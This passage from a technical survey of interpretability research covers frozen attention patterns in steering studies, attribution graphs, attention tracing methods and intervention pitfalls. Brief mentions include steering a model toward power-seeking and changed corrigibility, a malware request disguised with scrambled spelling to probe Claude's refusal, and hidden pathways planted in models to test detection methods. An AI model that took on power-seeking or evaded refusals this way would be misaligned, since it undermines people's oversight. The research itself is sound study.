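These studies use different models, tasks and edits, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In the introspection study by Zou and colleagues, a model reports which of ten positions, if any, the researchers altered. This study is useful here because a single edit has both kinds of effect.

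They found two groups of heads that contribute to the answer. Replacing the outputs of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, changes whether the model reports an alteration. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, influence which position the model names.

For the gate heads, the researchers removed either the value term or the pattern term from the change in each head's output. The table shows how often the models then named the right position, for concepts that they locate relatively well:

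| Model | Neither term removed | Pattern term removed | Value term removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 38.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% | 67.8% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.7% | 74.1% | 13.9% |

Values matter more than patterns in all three models, although the difference is much smaller in Llama. (The value term again includes the interaction.)

The heads' attention still seems to matter for how they read the new values. For concepts that the models locate well, the main components of the value changes were only 1.04 to 1.22 times as large as for concepts that they locate poorly, but the heads' attention weights lined up with those components 1.13 to 3.85 times as well.

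The router heads, by contrast, attend more to the token just after the altered one when the researchers inject a concept. The researchers then kept the injection where it was and, without editing any value vectors, forced all of the router heads' attention at the end of the prompt onto the token after a different candidate. On average, Qwen named the new position in 63.2% of trials and the altered one in 1.6%, while Llama named the new position in 70.0% and the altered one in 3.9%. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which named the new position in 36.0% of trials and the altered one in 27.6%.

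The values at the new position must therefore already identify the candidate there, even though the researchers injected nothing into that position. The router heads only need to attend to the right position and copy the values there, much as Ouro does with the sentence about Carol.

But the two experiments measure different things. The first removes part of a change the injection caused, while the second imposes a pattern the model would never produce itself. Zou and colleagues didn't freeze every pattern. If they had, the injection could no longer have drawn the router heads to the altered position, so the models would probably have become much worse at naming that position, though they might still have reported that something had changed.

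### What could explain the different answers

#### Where the edit goes in

The disagreement is partly due to where the vector is added. A vector added to the queries can affect the output only by changing the attention patterns. The same vector added at every position reaches the values wherever a head attends, and much of its effect on the attention scores cancels out. A vector added at one position can affect other positions only if some head attends to that position, either already or because of the edit.

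Depth also matters, because a vector added near the end of the model has few later heads to redirect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering vectors trained to improve reasoning, describes one mechanism that works almost entirely through an MLP and relies very little on attention. According to Cheng and colleagues, the study's causal analysis covers only the last two layers. Its result may therefore be weak evidence about steering in the middle of a model, where researchers more often apply it.

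But the site of the edit can't be the whole explanation. In the introspection study, a single injection at one position affects the gate heads mainly through values, while its effect on the router heads depends on where they attend. Steering in the graph models acts on the residual stream at every position, as refusal steering does, yet freezing the attention patterns removes about half of its effect. The form of the edit could account for this difference, because a trained map, unlike a fixed vector, can change each position differently.

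#### Whether the task requires choosing a position

A model can refuse a harmless request without finding any particular word in it, but in the graph and letter tasks, a head must attend to a place in the prompt where the correct answer appears in order to copy it. This difference between the tasks fits the results better than the site of the edit does. It also fits the split in the introspection study, since the model must choose among the ten positions to name the altered one, but not to decide whether anything has changed.

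Query-space steering limits this explanation. Power-seeking and corrigibility also don't seem to require the model to find a particular token, yet Luo and colleagues produced both by changing only the queries. So a behaviour that doesn't require choosing a position can arise through values or through routing, depending on the edit. A more defensible claim is that steering will probably depend on new attention patterns if the task requires the model to choose a new position, though the converse need not hold.

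#### How the study measures success

Refusal is easy to produce because any of several phrases counts. Steering that raises the refusal rate to nearly 100% may also be stronger than necessary. If freezing the attention patterns weakened its effect by a third, the refusal rate might barely fall. A similar weakening could hurt performance much more in the letter task, where the answer must be one particular name out of ten. Repeating the refusal experiment with weaker steering, or measuring the change in the probability of a refusal, would show how much of the contrast between the tasks comes from these differences.

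The introspection study suggests that a strict measure alone doesn't create a routing effect. Its models also had to give one exact answer, yet removing the gate heads' pattern term did much less harm than removing their value term.

A related possibility is that some steering only pushes the output towards certain words, which wouldn't require any later head to attend to new positions. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared this kind of push with an edit that later steps build on. They first trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. When they changed the internal representation of one of these states, the models applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another.

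Steering with function vectors could make one model turn verbs into the past tense and another translate English into Spanish. But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that a correct prompt naturally causes at the same point, and at the natural size they did almost nothing. When Shih and colleagues reassigned the answer labels, part of the steering effect stayed attached to the old labels, as we would expect if the vectors push the model towards particular words.

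Refusal steering might work in a similar way, but the size of the vector isn't evidence that it does, because Cheng and colleagues added the difference between two averages of the model's own activations without rescaling it. An edit that later steps build on doesn't necessarily need new routing either. In one version of the state-tracking task, blocking a single attention link between two tokens removed 94% of the edit's effect. The edit depended on that link, but the link may have had the same weight before the edit. Shih and colleagues didn't freeze the attention patterns, so their results don't show whether the weight changed.

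Of the three explanations, the need to choose a position seems the best supported, though the site of the edit also limits what is possible. A study that held everything else constant would provide stronger evidence. For example, a researcher could build two steering vectors in the same way and add each at every position of the same layer. One would make the model refuse, and the other would make it answer with the second of two names in the prompt instead of the first. If choosing a position is what matters, freezing the attention patterns should weaken the second vector much more than the first.

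## Attribution graphs built on frozen attention, and what they leave out

In steering research, freezing the attention patterns shows whether an edit needs to change them to have its effect. Researchers building attribution graphs freeze the patterns so that the contributions a model's parts make to one another add up exactly and can be drawn as a graph. The graph shows what the attention heads carried between positions, but not why they attended to those positions.

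Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph explains one predicted token on one prompt. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths to this answer, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through components that promote that word's first letter in the right place in the acronym.

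### Replacing the MLPs

MLPs stay non-linear when the attention patterns are frozen, so their contributions don't simply add up. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced the MLPs with a transcoder, a separately trained network that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. The transcoder has a very large number of features, but only a few are active at any position. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable concept, such as the word "digital".

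Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The feature's input is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, and the feature is active if this input exceeds a threshold. An active feature writes its decoder vector, scaled by its activation. The researchers used cross-layer features, which read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token.

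The transcoder is only an approximation. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model and let attention run as usual, the result predicted the same token as the original on only half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts on which the original was very confident, so the test was harder than average.) To study a particular prompt, they therefore build what they call a local replacement model:

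1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features.
3. At every layer and position, add a constant error term, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.
4. Hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values.

On that prompt, the error terms guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. The outputs would match even if the transcoder's features never became active, since the error terms would then contain the MLPs' entire output.

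The error terms appear in the graph as separate nodes with no inputs, so a reader can see how much is unexplained. In one example, Claude refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

### Computing an edge

The other nodes in the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

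edge(s → t) = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the source's activation and w_st is the amount that one unit of the source adds to the target's input. The formula for w_st is simplest when each feature writes to only one layer. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, use such features to trace how a model processes images and text together. In slightly different notation, their formula is

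w_st = e_t · J d_s

d_s is the source's decoder vector, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and J is a matrix that carries a vector from the source's layer and position to the target's. J sums the contributions of every route between them through attention heads and the residual stream. If we ignore normalisation, a step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while a step through a head multiplies it by W_OV and by the recorded attention weight. For cross-layer features, Ameisen and colleagues add up the results for all the layers the source writes to before the target reads.

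Suppose the source has an activation of 2, and two heads carry it to the target's position. One head attends to the source's position with a weight of 0.75, and its OV circuit turns each unit of the source into 0.8 units of input for the target. The other attends with a weight of 0.25, and its OV circuit turns each unit into −0.4. Then w_st is 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the edge is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0.

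If the target's other edges sum to 0.5, its total input is 1.5. With a threshold of 1, the target is active. Without the source, its input would fall to 0.5 and it would switch off. So the contributions to a feature's input add up exactly, but because of the threshold, its output needn't change in proportion.

#### Stop-gradients

There are too many routes to list one by one, so the researchers compute the edges with a backward pass, the procedure used in training to calculate how a small change in each earlier value would affect a result. An ordinary backward pass would include the effect of each change on the attention patterns. To exclude that effect, the researchers apply a stop-gradient to the patterns, which makes the software treat them as constants. They also apply stop-gradients to the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs.

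*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how to do this in PyTorch with `.detach()`. One backward pass from a target gives the weights of all edges into it. A second forward pass with overwritten patterns is unnecessary, because the backward pass already treats the patterns as constant. Computing a graph took Hanna and Ameisen seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

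Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output by adding up the strengths of all the paths from the node to the output. For this step, they ignore the signs of the edges and scale those entering each node to sum to one. They then keep only the most influential nodes, which usually cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

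### Testing the graphs by changing features

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which might not work the way the original model does. To check, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's contribution in the original and see whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Cross-layer features make this harder. If a researcher added a feature's decoder vectors at layers 2 and 3 during a run, the MLP in layer 3 might already be responding to the change in layer 2, so the effect would count twice. The researchers avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

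1. Choose a range of layers and take their MLP outputs from an unedited run.
2. Adjust those outputs to reflect the feature's new activation.
3. Run the model with the MLP outputs in that range fixed at the adjusted values.
4. Let the MLPs after the range respond normally.

In one case, Haiku completed "calc: 36+59=". The graph had separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. This fits the graph well. But when they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict.

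These case studies test the direction of an effect better than its size. To change the output, the researchers often had to push features to negative values instead of switching them off. They also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

#### Whether the tests let attention change

In the case studies, the researchers also froze the original model's attention patterns at their unedited values, so these experiments couldn't test the assumption that attention can be held constant. Ameisen and colleagues point out that freezing makes direct edges "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the edge and the experiment measure the same linear effect. Testing longer chains is more informative. If feature A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will almost certainly reduce B's input, but the effect on C could still contradict the graph.

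An appendix reports two broader tests. In one, the researchers switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. They then checked whether pairs of features with more influence in the graph also showed larger effects. In the other, they made the same changes to the internal states of the local replacement model and the original model, and compared how later layers responded.

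| Test | Result | Attention in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Case studies | Mostly as the graph predicted | Frozen |
| Influence between features | Rank correlation of 0.72 | Probably frozen |
| Response of later layers | One layer on, cosine similarity of about 0.8 and normalised squared error of about 0.4 | Frozen |

The entry "probably frozen" is an inference. The appendix says this test used constrained patching, and the main text says the perturbation experiments hold attention fixed, but the appendix doesn't repeat this for the 0.72 figure. A footnote explicitly says that the researchers froze attention in the original model too when they compared later layers.

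The correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs rank connections sensibly over a short distance, since each edit covered only three layers. But it compares only sizes, not signs, so it doesn't show whether the graphs are right about which features activate others and which suppress them.

The two models' responses also diverge more in later layers, especially in size. The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation denominators are part of the cause, because the original model can rescale a change that the local replacement model passes on at full size.

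None of these results clearly shows how well the graphs predict an edit's effect when attention patterns can change in response. Repeating the 20-prompt test without freezing attention would be a natural way to test this. I expect the correlation to fall most on prompts where the model has to find information earlier in the text.

### Why the model looked there

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which leaving out attention makes their graphs "essentially useless". One is a simple induction prompt: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku correctly continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" and to the output. It therefore shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model predicted that word over any other.

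The graph leaves out the induction match, in which "Sally" followed an earlier "Aunt", because it treats the resulting attention pattern as given. The researchers call this a kind of regression, since earlier methods could explain induction in two-layer models.

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to the "B" in the question, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers searched further and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They guessed that an attention head attends to the marked option and copies its letter, but they couldn't confirm this from the graph.

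Leaving attention patterns out of the graph can also make a word look unimportant. In the acronym example, the graph shows "National" having very little influence on "DAG". The researchers suggest that the word mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph doesn't record.

A feature that appears in the graph can still have an edge with the wrong sign. In the toy head from earlier, suppose a feature at the second position raises the value there from 4 to 6 and the attention score from 0 to 2. With the feature active, the head gives this position a weight of 0.47, so the graph shows a positive edge of 0.47 × 2 = 0.94. But the head's output is 7.49 with the feature and 8.30 without it, so the feature lowers the output by about 0.8, because its positive contribution through the value is smaller than the loss from drawing attention away from the first position.

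### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that recovers some of this missing information. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) explains each attention score in terms of features and records which heads carried each edge.

A score depends on the residual stream at the reading position and at the position the head might attend to. If we write each of these as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs, with one feature from the query side and one from the key side:

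score(i, j) = Σ_f Σ_g a_f a_g (v_f · W_QK v_g)

Here f runs over the features at the reading position i, g runs over those at position j, and each v is the vector that a feature represents in the residual stream. W_QK is short for W_QᵀW_K. Further terms cover biases and the part of the residual stream that the features don't capture. Three features at one position and four at the other give 12 pairs to rank by size. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions.

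To connect the scores to the graph, they calculate head loadings, the amounts that individual heads contribute to an edge. In the earlier example, the edge of 1.0 was the sum of 1.2 from one head and −0.2 from the other. The original graph shows only the total. (Kamath and colleagues also multiply by the target's activation, which doesn't change the heads' relative shares.)

Dividing an edge is easy when only one layer separates the two features. Over several layers, a contribution can pass through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers therefore switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream into features, and trained one for every layer. Each edge then spans a single layer and passes through at most one head.

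To explain attention, the researchers gave up some of the simplicity that freezing had provided. Without transcoders, contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt in question.

#### Returning to Aunt Sally

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the end of the text. Their scores reflected both a general preference for names and a specific preference for the names of aunts and uncles. The researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these heads computed their keys. They edited roughly 3–10% of the model's heads because other heads partly compensate. Haiku then stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead.

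Like query-space steering, this edit could affect the output only by changing attention patterns, which the earlier case studies had held fixed.

The heads that marked "Sally" as following "Aunt" also seemed to respond to meaning. Their scores came mainly from a match between first-name features on "Sally" and features on "Aunt" that represent a title before a name. In the small models described earlier, the corresponding head almost always attended one position back, regardless of the words. The two findings may be compatible, because Kamath and colleagues set aside the role of position, and the heads would probably need information about position in a text with several titled names.

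Several matches can contribute to the same attention score. When the researchers changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended the prompt with "Aunt Mary", the heads matched the final "Mary" with "Sue", the token that had followed "Mary" earlier. Independently, they also matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both positions, so it would be incomplete to describe these heads as only matching repeated tokens.

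#### Correct answers and yellow bananas

For the question about World War II, the QK attributions support much of the earlier guess. Some heads tend to attend to options that carry a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers suppressed this feature on option B and injected it into A or C, again only on the key side, and report that the results supported the mechanism. They still couldn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

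The third example shows why it matters which head carries an edge. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but didn't find clear evidence of this. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong inputs from fairly similar features on "banana", so the inputs alone didn't explain why the answers differed.

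The difference was in which heads attended from the colour to "banana". What the researchers call concordance heads do this when the two match, and their output leads to "Yes", while discordance heads do it when the two don't match, and their output leads to "No". The pair "banana" and "yellow" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, and "banana" and "red" did the opposite. A graph that adds up all the heads doesn't show this difference.

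To test the explanation, the researchers kept the word "yellow" in the prompt but replaced some of the yellow signal with red in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", the concordance heads attended strongly from "23" to "5", but less to the second number when it was 6.

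These interventions are better evidence about routing than anything in the original graphs, because they change the attention patterns directly. But they were tried on only a handful of prompts, so it isn't clear how often the method would find an explanation for a randomly chosen prompt.

#### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain a position's score, but the weight that a head gives the position also depends on the scores of all the other positions. The toy head's scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the first position a weight of 0.79. If the other two scores rise to 2, the first position's weight falls to 0.33, even though its score and the feature pairs that explain it stay the same.

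A researcher can also compute QK attributions for the competing positions, and Kamath and colleagues found some interesting inhibitory effects that way. But their method doesn't automatically identify which of these positions mattered, so someone has to look through them by hand. This could be a serious limitation in long texts, where there may be thousands of competing positions.

### Tracing attention without a replacement model

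ACC++, a method from Boston University, includes the competition. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, look for whatever caused a head to attend from one position to another. They need only one forward pass through the original model, with no transcoder or sparse autoencoder:

1. Write the residual stream at the reading position as the sum of the token's vector and everything that earlier heads and MLPs wrote there.
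2. Use a singular value decomposition to split the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, with one direction on the query side and one on the key side.
3. Treat what each earlier component wrote along each query-side direction as a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax.
5. Remove them in that order, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold.

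The same procedure finds the signals on the key side. The researchers start with the components that directly affect the answer, trace what caused those components' attention, and repeat this for each earlier head they find.

The ranking uses the attention weight after the softmax, so it assigns no importance to a signal that raises every position's score equally. An older version used a linear stand-in for this weight and produced much larger graphs. On a task in which Gemma 2 2B has to identify which of two people received an object, the average graph had 7,086 edges with the older version and 215 with the new one. The new version also defines signals more precisely, so we can't attribute the reduction to the softmax alone.

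A language model described each signal from examples, and the descriptions were then tested to see whether they could be used to distinguish strong examples from random ones. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The method may therefore become harder to use in larger models, although the study covered only three models, including Pythia-160M, which is too few to establish a trend.

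ACC++ can also find different reasons for the same attention. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is "Kelly". One head in GPT-2 attends to "Kelly" partly because earlier heads have marked it as the second item in a pair. When the right answer is the first name in the pair, this cue doesn't help, and the same head relies on more general cues about the sentence's structure. An attribution graph built with frozen attention would probably show much the same edge from the correct name to the answer in both cases.

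ACC++ is also incomplete, because it doesn't trace what causes an MLP to write a signal that attracts attention. For the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Franco and colleagues found that an MLP in Gemma writes a signal at "is" that leads a later head to attend to geographic associations at "Dallas". That head then carries "Austin" to the end of the prompt. A transcoder can help explain what led the MLP to write the signal, so the two methods could work well together.

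Another weakness is the choice of threshold, which determines how many signals count as causes. The researchers set it with a rule of thumb for each model and dataset.

### Graphs in current use

Researchers still use graphs with frozen attention. Hanna and Ameisen built them for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to find out whether a model plans a word before producing it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model predicts "an", the correct article if the next word is "accountant". Its graph shows features for "accountant" activating features that promote "an".

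Hanna and Ameisen say that their direct effects are exact, given the model's attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and that they leave out effects on those quantities. "Exact" refers to the arithmetic of the local replacement model. It doesn't guarantee that the transcoders found the mechanism the original model uses, so the researchers also tested the features directly. Switching off the planning features lowered the probability of "an" in cases where the model had been right, and multiplying the features by five raised it in cases where the model had been wrong.

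Freezing attention probably doesn't weaken this conclusion much. The planning features are active at "is", which is also where the model chooses between "a" and "an", so their influence doesn't need to pass through another position. The graph shows less about how the model arrived at "accountant", because heads had to collect information from the earlier words.

Attention matters more in their study of rhyming couplets. In the larger models, features for "near the end of a line" become active near the end of the second line. According to Hanna and Ameisen, these features cause heads to attend to the end of the first line and bring back its rhyme. Their graphs can show the rhyme moving from the first line to the second, but not what made the heads attend there, so the researchers provide separate evidence for that step. It seems right to use such a graph to find a possible mechanism, and then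 to test any claim about attention separately.

The graphs that Yang and colleagues built for a model that processes images as well as text have the same limitation, because they also hold the attention patterns constant. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists attention routing among the things that transcoder attributions don't cover.

### Adding attention to the graph

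Another approach is to make attention itself easier to break down. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that leaves most of a model's attention connections with no effect. In ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. This makes edges easier to explain, but the explanation applies to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

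OpenMOSS, an interpretability research group, instead replaces attention layers with components that are easier to interpret. Its earlier paper, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), combined transcoder graphs with an analysis of attention. The researchers first isolated a small graph, then interpreted the QK circuits involved. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which imitates an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Only a few of these heads are active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. Lorsa is meant to separate behaviours that a model spreads across several ordinary heads or combines within one.

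According to the project page for OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, the group combined Lorsa with transcoders in February 2026 to form Complete Replacement Models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that anyone could generate attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B on the website Neuronpedia. Lorsa's small attention heads appear as nodes alongside the transcoder features. Selecting a head shows which query and key features contributed most to where it attends.

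This puts the reasons for attention into the graph, which Ameisen and colleagues named as an important direction for future work, but it means approximating a second part of the model. Kamath and colleagues tried a different transcoder-like replacement for attention layers and set it aside because errors built up from layer to layer and error nodes dominated the graph. A complete replacement model could have the same problem, so it needs the same kind of test as the original graphs, but with the original model's attention free to change.

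## How frozen-pattern results can mislead, and the controls that help

A frozen-pattern run can pass the no-edit check and still misrepresent the intact model. It combines attention patterns from one run with values from another, and it keeps the patterns from changing in response to the edit as they normally would. The result also depends on which position the researcher edits, what they put there and how they average over prompts.

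### Combinations the model never produces

A model's attention patterns and values normally change together. Freezing the patterns separates them, so a head may put most of its weight on a position whose new content would never have received that weight. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows why mixing two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the states a model normally reaches fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which lies outside. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. The paper's proof concerns the coordinates of a single vector, but similar reasoning applies to a head's pattern and its values.

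Grant and colleagues call activations outside the usual range harmless when the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, but pernicious when it activates a pathway that normal inputs don't use. In the pernicious case, the model may give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when a researcher patches only one direction of an activation. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first differs by 1 between two prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is the same for both prompts. Copying the whole activation from one prompt to the other therefore leaves the output unchanged. But copying only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes both numbers by 0.5, which changes the output. A researcher could easily conclude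 that the diagonal direction carries the information distinguishing the prompts.

They found such a direction in an MLP of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP didn't reduce it at all. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

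#### How to detect a wrong mechanism

To test whether such cases can be detected, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt and activate only when an edit pushes the model into an unusual state. By switching the pathways off, they could identify exactly which edits had succeeded because of them.

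On a task about gendered pronouns, measuring how far an edited state lies from natural ones failed to identify the edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Two such measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others.

A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the normal range of every later MLP neuron in runs that gave the same answer, then repeated the edited run with each neuron forced back into its range. If much of the decision disappeared, the decision had depended on activity outside the normal range. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. In the three larger models, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was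 unusual.

Researchers could apply the same test to a frozen-pattern run, but a pass would be only weak reassurance, because freezing tends to produce unusual combinations of ordinary parts.

It isn't clear how common the problem is in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. The edits in that experiment were optimised and couldn't use the directions known to carry the answer. None of these experiments froze attention patterns.

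#### Learned edits and natural ones

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, froze attention patterns. They compared two ways of making a model behave as if it had read a different sentence. One copies the whole residual stream at a position from a run on that sentence. The other copies only one direction, which they trained to make the model give that sentence's answer. They did this at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six models with up to 1 billion parameters.

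With the later attention patterns frozen, copying the whole state kept 90% of its total effect, while the learned directions kept 61%. The learned directions also had larger effects than the whole state in most places, and freezing removed 58% of this excess. This is partly because a learned direction can raise a head's attention to a position even when the natural difference between the two sentences wouldn't.

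The table shows three examples from Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first two come from the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and the third from a sentence ending "I felt very". An effect of 1 means that the edit changed the answer as much as replacing the whole input did. (The whole-state figure is the position's effect alone or its added effect alongside another part of the sentence, whichever looked larger in training data.)

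| Edited position | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, patterns frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "very", layer 12 | About 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

At "cherished", the whole state has little effect, so the learned direction's routing effect comes mostly from the way the researchers trained the edit. A researcher who looked only at the learned direction would wrongly conclude that the information there works through routing. At "very", the learned direction keeps most of its effect under freezing even though the whole state has almost none. An edit that still works under freezing is therefore not evidence that the edit uses the model's normal mechanism.

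The control is to copy the whole state from a real prompt at the same place, first with the attention patterns free and then with them frozen. If a learned or handmade edit has a much larger effect than copying the whole state, its result under freezing probably reflects the edit more than the model.

### Compensation that freezing prevents

In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues edited roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but they needed to edit fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the others. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts attending to it, and they leave closer study for future work.

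A frozen-pattern run can overstate an edit's effect on the intact model. Tests of attribution graphs can't detect this error if they also freeze attention in the original model.

Compensation can even occur within a single head. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe a head that gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each, with a value of 1 at both. Blocking one position makes the softmax move that position's weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. They call this attention self-repair and found it in all the language models they tested.

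Now suppose an edit erases everything at the first position, so that its value becomes 0 and its key no longer attracts attention. If the head can recompute its attention pattern, it reads only from the second position and still outputs 1. Freezing the pattern keeps half the weight on the erased position, so the output falls to 0.5 and the edit appears to have a large effect that it doesn't have when the pattern is free to change.

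#### Backup heads

Self-repair between components, where some components compensate for the removal of others, is better known. McGrath and colleagues described it in 2023 as the Hydra effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured it in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Three heads normally write most of the answer. Removing them lowered the logit difference in favour of "Mary" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads' outputs at their original values, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

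Fixing a head's output prevents it from compensating at all, while freezing its attention pattern prevents only the compensation that requires attending to different positions. This experiment doesn't show how much of the compensation is of that kind. Changes in normalisation can also produce self-repair, but they aren't the main explanation here. With the normalisation denominators fixed, removing the main heads still increased the backup heads' importance by about 80% as much as when the denominators could change.

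#### Recruitment or release

Researchers disagree about what self-repair is. In the usual account, removing a component activates a dormant backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the compensating components already oppose the removed one in the intact model, and removing it simply releases that opposition. They studied models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry about half of the verdict, and the researchers varied the strength of that signal, λ, from its normal value of 1 through 0 to a full reversal at −1. If a downstream component switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines:

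contribution = own part + γλ

A component with a negative γ works against the signal. Of the 81 downstream components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of about 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in that task, but the study covers only one kind of question and one answer position.

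Both accounts may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one at a time from Pythia-410M. As it removes them, the backup heads' response grows, and other heads that normally suppress copying stop doing so.

Freezing attention patterns prevents later heads from compensating for an edit by attending somewhere new, but components can still compensate through their values or through an MLP. If an edit has a larger effect with the patterns frozen than with them free, blocked compensation is a likely cause. To check, a researcher can measure each later head's contribution in both runs and look for heads that respond only when their patterns are free.

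### Editing a token where heads rest

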